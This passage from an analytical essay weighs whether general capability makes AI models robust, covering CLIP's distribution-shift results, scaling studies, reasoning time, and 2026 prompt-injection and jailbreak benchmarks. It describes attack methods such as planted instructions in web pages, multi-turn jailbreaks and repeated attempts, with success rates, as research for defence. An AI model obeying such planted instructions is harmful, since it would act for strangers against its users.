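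Pretraining on the 21,000-category version of ImageNet raised the score on photographs of clothes that varied in size, angle, zoom and how much was hidden by 3.2 points, from 55.1 to 58.3. It raised the score on ordinary pictures by the same amount, so the gap between the two didn't shrink. On ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions, it cut the error rate by only about one point. A larger network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an error rate of 24.2% there instead of 57.5%. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, so it is unclear whether the renditions were still unfamiliar to that network.

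*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the conclusion that artificial changes reveal little about natural ones. Every method that had helped with artificial damage also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment and AugMix together gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because an artificial change helps when it resembles the natural one, as artificial blur resembles real blur. It does little for ImageNetV2, where nobody can say exactly what changed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also cites an estimate that correcting for how ImageNetV2's makers selected pictures reduces the accuracy drop from 11–14 points to 3.6. If so, much of the drop that other methods failed to fix came from how the pictures were selected, not from a weakness in the models.

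### CLIP's results

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. OpenAI's *CLIP* explains that the model is trained to predict which of 32,768 snippets of text came with a given image. To use it as a classifier, a user supplies the names of the categories, and the model picks the one that best fits the image. This requires no labelled examples from ImageNet.

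OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
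| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Both models score 76.2% on ordinary photographs, so the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. It is very large by earlier standards, but some of it is misleading. The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A arises partly because the test was built from images that a close relative of ResNet-101 misclassified. CLIP also scores higher on renditions than on ordinary photographs because ImageNet-R uses only 200 categories that are fairly easy to tell apart. On ImageNetV2, which has neither problem, CLIP roughly halves the usual drop, from 11.9 points to 6.1.

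OpenAI's explanation is that other models "cheat" by learning the benchmark. To test this, its researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy over seven other test sets did not improve. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) describes more generally how training on a particular dataset can improve accuracy on that dataset but make a model less robust elsewhere. Part of CLIP's advantage may therefore come from not having learned patterns specific to ImageNet, rather than from additional knowledge.

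### Words or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, most obviously in its use of language. If it was robust because it had learned from captions what dragonflies and shovels are, its results would be good evidence that robustness needs knowledge from more than one kind of input. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes of its robustness.

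The first experiment kept the pictures the same and changed the supervision. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written for 463,622 of its training photographs. One picture of a payphone had the title "A Phone Call at Night". They trained one network on these photographs with the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary category labels. On most natural shifts, the two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text half of OpenAI's trained model, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

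Then they kept the varied pictures and removed nearly all the language:

1. They took a collection of almost 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, on which CLIP's method was known to produce robust models.
2. They started from a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph.
3. They searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, which gave them labels for about 1.7 million pictures, and threw the rest of the text away.
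4. They trained the network further on those labels.

It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also tested the remaining explanations. Training on random subsets of a collection lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness, which counts against size as the explanation. Wording the categories for CLIP in more than a hundred different ways made no real difference, and neither did training on ImageNet with methods that, like CLIP's, learn by matching pairs. They concluded that the variety of the training images is the main cause, and that language helps indirectly, because captions let developers use varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

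That is the best experiment on this question, and it makes the case for language much weaker. However, the networks were poor classifiers, and the one trained on ImageNet's captions got only 31.5% right on ImageNet. The captions were mostly titles and tags, and 94% of the pictures had text that included the category's name, so the captions may have taught little that a label doesn't. Richer descriptions might do more. The experiments also changed which pictures the networks saw but did not measure how varied those pictures were. Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways too, and variety is the most likely of several explanations.

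Some researchers still dispute the conclusion. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) defends a role for captions and notes that the effect of a dataset's size is hard to separate from the effects of its contents, its filtering and the training method. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) lists further evidence against such a role, including a model that matched CLIP's effective robustness without language supervision. More recently, *CLIMP* (2026) argued that a network's design can matter more than the amount of data. Its best model beat the best rival design by an average of 2.0 points over five shifted tests, a small gain compared with CLIP's, and the rival did better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

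### Familiar pictures

CLIP may have done well on sketches and tattoos because the web has many pictures of them. In that case, ImageNet-R is hardly a shift for CLIP, though it is one for a network trained on ImageNet. Some of the test pictures might even have been in CLIP's training data, since many of the pictures in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R came from public websites.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by training new CLIP models on a public collection of web images after deleting the pictures most similar to those in a test set. This hurt performance more than deleting random or dissimilar pictures did, so familiarity explains some of the advantage, but probably not all of it. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) summarizes such experiments as showing that CLIP remains strongly robust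 without the similar pictures and must have learned something more general.

CLIP's broad training didn't prepare it well for handwritten digits. It learned to read text in images fairly well, but according to OpenAI it got only 88% of the digits in MNIST right, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor performance on images that the training data didn't cover. Small networks trained only on MNIST do much better. If CLIP had a general understanding of what a 7 is, a handwritten 7 shouldn't be so much harder for it to recognize than a printed one.

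### Chat models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still usually use ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R to test how models like CLIP handle natural shifts, as in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). Scores on these datasets are harder to find for the multimodal chat models that most people now use. The available tests of those models mostly cover ordinary ImageNet photographs or artificially damaged ones.

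In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs because many of the original labels were wrong or incomplete. The new labels raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 76.4% to 82.4%, and Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 68.7% to 76.7%. SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, reached 87.1%. The best score, 90.0%, still came from EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, so a general chat model was not the best tool for this narrow task under familiar conditions.

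The order changed on the 1,894 photographs where the new annotators gave a single label that contradicted ImageNet's. GPT-4o got 38.3% of these right and EVA-02 got 26.8%. EVA-02 had presumably learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes, which fits OpenAI's comparison with past exam papers.

Label errors in ImageNet also affect measured effective robustness. A network trained on ImageNet gets credit for repeating these errors. CLIP doesn't get that credit, so its ordinary accuracy looks too low and its effective robustness too high. The new labels raised SigLIP 2's score by 3.0 points and lowered EVA-02's by 0.1. An error of about 3 points would matter for CLIP's 5.8-point advantage on ImageNetV2 but would hardly affect its 35-point advantage on sketches.

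Scores also depend on how researchers ask the question. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 10 to 15% when they replaced random wrong options with ones that a classifier tends to confuse with the correct answer. A chat model may therefore appear to have solved a shifted test only because the wrong options were easy to reject.

Artificial damage to images still lowers accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same series as Qwen3-VL, on several collections of pictures that require fine distinctions. Under the strongest blur, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 74.0% to 64.3% on one collection and from 96.7% to 82.9% on another. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because blur removes some of the detail that fine distinctions need. A model that takes instructions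 in language can also go wrong because of how the instructions are worded. On the first collection, misleading wording lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions from 71.5% to 28.7%, well below guessing, and missing visual detail doesn't explain that drop.

Unfamiliar fields are probably now a harder test than sketches or toys. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, warns that models which do well on everyday photographs may get much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots, and pictures with unusual lighting or viewpoints. *RemoteShield* (2026), on images of the Earth from above, reports that high scores on clean pictures don't guarantee reliable behaviour in practice. Both summarise earlier work rather than measure the newest systems, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL.

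A high ImageNet-A score from one of those leading models would be hard to interpret anyway. The photographs and their labels have been public since 2019, and outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data for them. Kisel and colleagues kept their new labels private at first, which prevents a model from memorising them, but it could still have seen the photographs. A better test would use photographs taken after training ended, in places and fields that earlier collections left out.

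### Broad data and broad knowledge

CLIP was much more robust to natural shifts than earlier classifiers, without much understanding of the world. It did only slightly better than guessing at counting the objects in an image or judging how close the nearest car was, both of which a seven-year-old can do at least roughly. So a model can become much more robust without common sense. CLIP did have more varied training data than earlier classifiers.

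The results fit Rohin Shah's expectation that breadth of training matters more than size. Training on a different collection of pictures changed a network's effective robustness, but using more or fewer pictures from the same collection did not. The results also support a modest form of the sufficiency claim, since general training improved robustness to natural shifts without any special defence. But CLIP still got about 40% of the sketches wrong, and an attacker can fool it with something as simple as a written word.

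The evidence on whether robust models need general understanding is less clear than it looks. A network that has seen dragonflies on leaves, fingers and garden tools has learned that a patch of yellow doesn't make a banana, which is knowledge even if no caption stated it. None of these experiments tested whether the variety has to extend beyond the task, because the Flickr pictures showed every kind of thing.

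The shopfronts would make a good test. Researchers could train one network only on shopfronts from fifty countries other than France, then compare it on French shopfronts with a general model trained on all kinds of data except French shops. If the narrow network did as well, broad data about one task would be enough for this kind of robustness. If the general model did clearly better, and stayed ahead as the narrow network was trained on more shopfronts, that would be the evidence currently missing for the claim that general understanding is necessary.

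## Do larger and more capable models resist deliberate attack better?

Broad training made CLIP much better at recognising sketches and objects at odd angles, but nobody had designed those pictures to fool it. If general capability is enough for robustness, models should also become harder to fool deliberately as they improve. Researchers have tested this by making models larger, training them on more data and, more recently, letting them reason for longer before they answer.

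### Thirteen points for ten times the size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Their attack success rate is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly at first and gets wrong after an alteration. If $N$ is the number of parameters, the line that best fits the models' average rates, in per cent, is

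$$\text{attack success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

Multiplying $N$ by ten adds 1 to the logarithm, so it lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The line gives 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. The line can't hold indefinitely, because it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and then turns negative.

More data seemed to help much less. On its own, a tenfold increase in training pictures went with a drop of 3.2 points, but larger models also tend to get more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted model size and data together, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a drop of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a drop of only 0.5. The largest DINOv2 model, which learned from 142 million carefully selected pictures, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but had about 155 times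 as much data. Rohin Shah expected breadth of training to matter more than size. These figures suggest a larger role for size than he gave it, but they don't refute him, because the number of pictures is a poor measure of their variety.

The average covers random changes of colour and brightness, two families of see-through geometric patterns, pasted-in objects, artificial damage such as noise and blur, and the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R. None of these depends on the model under test, so "attack" is a loose term for them. The 13 points therefore reflect how well larger models cope with strange pictures. They are much weaker evidence of how well those models resist an attacker who searches for the change that most harms one particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues leave that kind of attack to future work.

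They also showed six people pictures with one of the geometric patterns and had them choose among ten categories with no time limit. People got more than 93% right at every strength of the pattern. At the greatest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people could recognise. One of the models closest to people was a ResNet-50 trained on a similar pattern, although an ordinary ResNet-50 was among the most fragile models in the study. The extra training added no parameters or general knowledge, and it didn't protect the network when the pattern came in new colours.

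### An attacker who aims at the model

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, letting an attacker shift each colour value by up to eight steps. The best networks scored almost 100% on the unaltered photographs but only 71% under attack.

To find out whether scale could close this gap, they put networks of 6 to 316 million parameters through adversarial training on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$. In its simplest form, for artificial pictures as good as real ones, it is

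$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $n$ is the number of training pictures, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large.

Their best network reached 73.7% accuracy under attack, a record at the time. The formula implies that accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. This is nearly a billion times what the record network needed, and would take 25,000 of the best AI chips then available roughly 3,000 years. An extrapolation over so many powers of ten could easily be wrong by a lot, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for scale alone to be a practical solution.

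Three members of the research team also had trouble labeling the 2,629 attacked photographs that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labeled all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of those, most of the labelers gave the same wrong answer as the network, for instance because the attack had made the picture look like a different animal. Without the 727 pictures, the network scored 79.5% and people 96.5%.

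That leaves a gap of 17 points, but the comparison favours people because the attack searched for the network's weaknesses rather than theirs. Three researchers are also a very small sample. The same caution applies to GPT-4, which had no special training for the task and still recognised 44% of the pictures that the specialist network got wrong.

Buck Shlegeris predicted robust image classifiers by 2030 from larger models, adversarial training and a few clever ideas. On these figures, most of the improvement will have to come from the clever ideas. Scale does make adversarial training more effective, though. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called AdvXL trained a network of about a billion parameters on some 5 billion examples. The network classified 71% of ImageNet pictures correctly when an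 attacker could shift each colour value by four steps, over 10 percentage points more than earlier work.

### Language models of different sizes

Language models are a better test of the sufficiency claim than image classifiers. Larger language models are also more capable in general, while a much larger image classifier can still be limited to recognizing its categories.

In the later of their two studies, Howe and colleagues attacked models from the Pythia family and from Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba. When Pythia models had to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time on the largest, with about 12 billion. When they had to detect spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When they had to say which of two words was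 longer, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed.

Chance differences in training affected robustness about as much as model size did. In their first study, Howe and colleagues compared copies of the same model saved at slightly different points near the end of training. The difference in robustness between copies could be larger than the gain from doubling the model's size, and sometimes larger than the gain from a tenfold increase. The suggested explanation is that training can reach many solutions that do equally well on ordinary messages, but only some of them withstand an attack, and ordinary training doesn't favor those at any model size.

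Size helped more reliably when Howe and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on refusing harmful requests. Each model was harder to break than the next smaller one. But these versions had already had safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three of the same chat models and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. According to Zaremba and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ren and others found that models with more pretraining tended to do worse on jailbreak tests.

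Adversarial training had a much clearer effect than size. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each example took more to process.

The large models also resisted unfamiliar attacks better. The models had trained against text added at the end of a message. When the attacker's text appeared slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their protection and the small ones lost much of it. When it appeared at the very beginning, no model reliably kept its protection. Howe and colleagues think the large models may have learned something general, such as to ignore a suspicious ending, though a person would apply the same rule to a suspicious beginning.

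### Why slopes matter more than levels

A success rate below 5% sounds reassuring, but it holds only for an attacker with a fixed budget. Howe and colleagues found that attackers who spent more computing power succeeded more often, in a smooth and predictable way, even against models with adversarial training. They therefore asked how much an attacker has to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more. The results lie roughly on a line when both axes are logarithmic, which means that

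$$C_{\text{attack}} = k \, C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

$C_{\text{defence}}$ is the computing power used for adversarial training, and $C_{\text{attack}}$ is the computing power the attacker then needs. The level $k$ is how much computing power an attack takes to begin with, and the slope $s$ is how fast that amount grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that the slope $s$ is 0.5 and that an attacker needs 1,000 times as much computing power as they have. If both sides double their budgets, the computing power needed for an attack grows by a factor of $2^{0.5}$, or 1.41, while the attacker's budget grows by a factor of 2. The shortfall shrinks with every doubling and is gone after 20, so a high starting level only delays the attacker. If $s$ were 1.2 instead, the computing power needed would grow by a factor of 2.3 each time, and even a defender who started far behind would eventually get ahead.

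For every model size in the study, the slope was below 1, so attackers gain if both sides keep doubling the resources they put into a given model. But defenders can also switch to a larger model. The lines for larger models were higher, and Howe and colleagues think that if this trend continues, an attack could eventually take more resources than the defence. Gleave, who worked on the same project, was more pessimistic in 2024. He said that defenders needed orders of magnitude more resources than attackers, and that model size hardly changed the balance, because larger models are harder to exploit but attackers also gain more by exploiting them.

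The comparison makes defenders look worse off than they are, because a developer does adversarial training once, while these attackers had to search again for every message. Someone who wants to get a million spam emails past a filter would have to run a million searches, unless one attack works on many messages. However, the optimistic forecast extends a trend from models with at most 12 billion parameters. It also concerns models with adversarial training, so even if it comes true, it won't show that capability is enough without separate work on robustness.

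### Longer thinking

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can vary how long they spend on this. More time generally makes them better at mathematics, programming and other tasks. If it also makes them harder to fool, that would be good evidence for the sufficiency claim, because the improvement would have come without any work aimed specifically at robustness.

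Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether thinking for longer helped two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks they hadn't been trained against. In one task, the models had to do arithmetic and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the models thought for longer. The same happened in most cases when the models looked up facts on a web page containing planted false instructions.

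Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing how long it was thinking. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, then tried those prompts at the other levels:

| Thinking time | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
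| Prompts from other levels that worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Attackers needed about 23 attempts to succeed at the top level, about twice as many as at the bottom. That is a real improvement, but patient attackers still got through. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

When an automated attacker could freely rephrase requests for harmful information, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how much thinking time the model had. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the rules rather than the model's reasoning. Much dangerous information also has innocent uses, and once a request no longer shows a bad purpose, answering it may not break any rule. They compare the model to a judge, whom more time helps to apply a clear law correctly but not to fix a law with loopholes. This is a fair defence of the model, but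 it implies that capability can't make a system robust until somebody has decided what the system should do.

In some cases, a little more thinking also made an attack more successful, before a lot more made it fail. With very little time to think, the model apparently couldn't follow the pattern the attacker wanted it to copy. Capability can therefore help the attacker too, because a model has to be good at following instructions before anyone can use them to mislead it.

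Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in 12 smaller open models when they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 tokens to 16,000. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lower limit and about 75% at the higher one. Its success rate at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's results.

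But these figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning as well, longer thinking made every kind of failure more common. In one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. A simple calculation shows why. If each token has at least a small chance $p$ of giving something away, the chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

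$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If each reasoning token independently has a chance $p$ of one in 10,000 of containing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much a failure during reasoning matters depends on the attacker's aim. A secret is lost as soon as it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read, but a model that considers a planted instruction and then rejects it has done nothing wrong. Failures matter more if the model can use tools while it is still reasoning.

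Longer thinking also helped only a little against altered pictures. OpenAI's image-reading version of o1 gave wrong answers on 46% of a set of attacked photographs, and on 39% at the longest thinking time shown. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), from the laboratory behind the CIFAR-10 estimates, proposes that this is because a model can reason its way past an attack only if it still perceives the picture well enough to follow instructions about it.

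In one test, researchers told three models to ignore some text in a picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make the models repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder against the model with the most adversarial training, but it didn't help the model with none, even though the researchers had written a correct start to its answer. In another test, a reasoning model gained little from longer thinking until McDonald and colleagues gave the part that processes images some adversarial training, after which it gained much more. Longer thinking seems to multiply the robustness a model already has, so it is a poor substitute for training the model to be robust.

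### What attackers can still do to the models of 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 solve famous open problems in mathematics. A much more basic test is to read a web page or an email without obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A competent human assistant who read "forward all of this to the following address" in a letter would know that it wasn't an order from the boss.

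The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark for this with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic published the following results in July 2026, as told in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
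| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0 |

All but one of these models are Anthropic's own, and a company chooses which comparisons to publish. Still, the progress is substantial. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which attackers given ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and up to 92% of the time against competing models. The two tests may not be equally hard.

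The success rate for a single attempt greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 only 4.7% of the time, but attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate for 100 attempts would be over 99%, so some cases evidently hold up under repeated attempts.

A model's resistance to attack also depends on the setting in which it is used. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. Capability can't explain the difference between the two settings, because the model was the same in both.

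OpenAI reports much lower attack success rates for its models than Gray Swan does. Since GPT-5.3, the company has trained its models against GPT-Red, an internal model that learns to attack them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. But about 3.8% of a set of stronger injections still worked, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, and Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 20% of the time within 15 attempts. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different kinds of attack and numbers of attempts. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a model resists the attacks it trained on much better than attacks developed by others.

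In October 2026, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks matter more for an agent that reads other people's web pages all day, and a failure rate of nearly 3% is high for that use.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be even harder to mislead. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, built around long office tasks, is the only known benchmark on which any attack against that model has succeeded. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that its attacks work where others fail. If the claim is true, though, the model's perfect record on other benchmarks didn't mean it was safe.

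Conversations give attackers further opportunities, because they can rephrase a refused request or approach it gradually. Cisco tested 15 models from five developers, both with single messages and with whole conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates in per cent:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
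|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.1 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (xAI) | 34.1 | 88.3 |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of attacks on it in conversations to 43.5%, which fits OpenAI's findings about thinking time. All of these models are older than the ones in Gray Swan's table, but their order is still informative. In conversations, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models of its time, as against Nova Micro, a small, cheap model. Nova Micro may have been too weak to give some of the harmful answers attackers wanted, which would make it safer but not more robust.

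### Capability or effort?

Anthropic's more capable models tend to be harder to mislead, and the newer and stronger ones are mostly at the top of Gray Swan's table. If capability were the cause, the order should hold in other tests, but it often doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, although it resisted injections slightly better. In a test with web browsers and no added safeguards, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 but 0.93% against Sonnet 5, which is from the company's cheaper line.

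Mythos 5 is a clearer case. It did very well on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic reports that it was broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across the company's wider tests of attacks on agents. Anthropic also applies this finding to Fable 5. Fable 5 is at least as capable overall as Opus 5, which improves on Opus 4.8, so a considerable gain in capability seems to have brought little general gain in resistance.

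OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) comes closest to varying the effort spent on robustness while holding capability constant. It presents the project as a way to make safety grow along with capability, which would hardly be necessary if greater capability brought safety by itself. OpenAI gave the training as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. Help Net Security notes that scores for general capability and for refusing harmless requests did not change. So robustness improved a lot without any measurable gain in capability, and the improvement did not come from refusing requests indiscriminately.

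Safeguards outside the model have a similar effect. In the browser test, Anthropic added one program that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that checks risky actions before they happen. The attack success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.7% to zero in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample with one try each, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Even so, developers can evidently add a good deal of protection without improving the model's own understanding.

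This evidence suggests that effort is the main reason developers differ, but it isn't conclusive. Companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards, so nobody can compare spending with success rates. Capability and effort probably also work together. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each attacked example and applied it more widely, and reasoning models gained most from thinking time when they already had some robustness. A weak model might have gained much less from the training GPT-5.6 Sol received. This interaction isn't enough to support the sufficiency claim, which implies that capable models will be robust without the special training, because the best results of 2026 come from models that had a lot of it.

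Greater capability also makes attacks more effective. GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that resists human attackers may therefore fail much more often once ordinary attackers can use an AI system as good as GPT-Red.

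## Can a narrow system be made robust without general knowledge?

Capable general models still need special training to resist attack, but robustness might still require general understanding. A single narrow system that is robust without such understanding would prove that it isn't required. Such systems exist, though the clear cases involve either very small tasks or very limited kinds of attack.

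### Perfect play and proven limits

A tic-tac-toe program can be impossible to beat. It searches every continuation of the game and gives each position a value for the player about to move: 1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a forced loss. If $s$ is an unfinished position and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, then

$$V(s) = \max_m \big[-V(s_m)\big]$$

The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Only 5,478 positions can arise, so a computer can quickly evaluate them all and find that the empty board is worth 0. A program that always picks a move with the highest value never loses and needs no knowledge beyond the rules.

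This guarantee covers legal moves on a board that the program has recorded correctly. If the program had to read a paper board through a camera, an opponent could draw a sloppy nought that the vision software mistakes for a cross, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

So the necessity claim is false if taken literally. Its defenders can restrict it to tasks that are too large to search exhaustively or whose inputs nobody can list. Exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible as tasks grow. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, says that the game has a proven solution on a 5 by 5 board but not on a 6 by 6 board. The full board is 19 by 19 and allows about $10^{172}$ positions.

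Some image classifiers also come with mathematical guarantees. In a method called randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has a network label them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the picture hardly moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't swing many votes. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is more than half, no change smaller than

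$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and 84% of the votes, $R$ is about 0.5.

The guarantee covers every change within that limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It has a small, stated chance of being wrong, because the program estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies. It also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a cow that the network mislabels "beach" will keep that label. The limit is tight, so rotations, fog and new photographs mostly fall outside it. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, a change of 0.5 shifts each colour value by a third of one step on a 255-step scale. The two-step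 limit used earlier for photographs of cows allows a total change of about 3.0, six times as much.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives results for DensePure, a leading method of this kind in 2022. It correctly labelled 77.8% of ImageNet pictures with a guarantee against changes of up to 0.5, and 54.6% with a guarantee up to 1.5. (The page divides both limits by 255, apparently by mistake.) On unaltered pictures it scored 84%, compared with 91% for the best classifier without a guarantee. The proofs don't require the network to know anything about the world, so the claim that robustness needs general knowledge looks wrong for bounded changes, at least for the pictures that get a certificate. For unrestricted examples, FAR.AI knew of no effective defence outside toy settings.

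### How to beat a superhuman Go program

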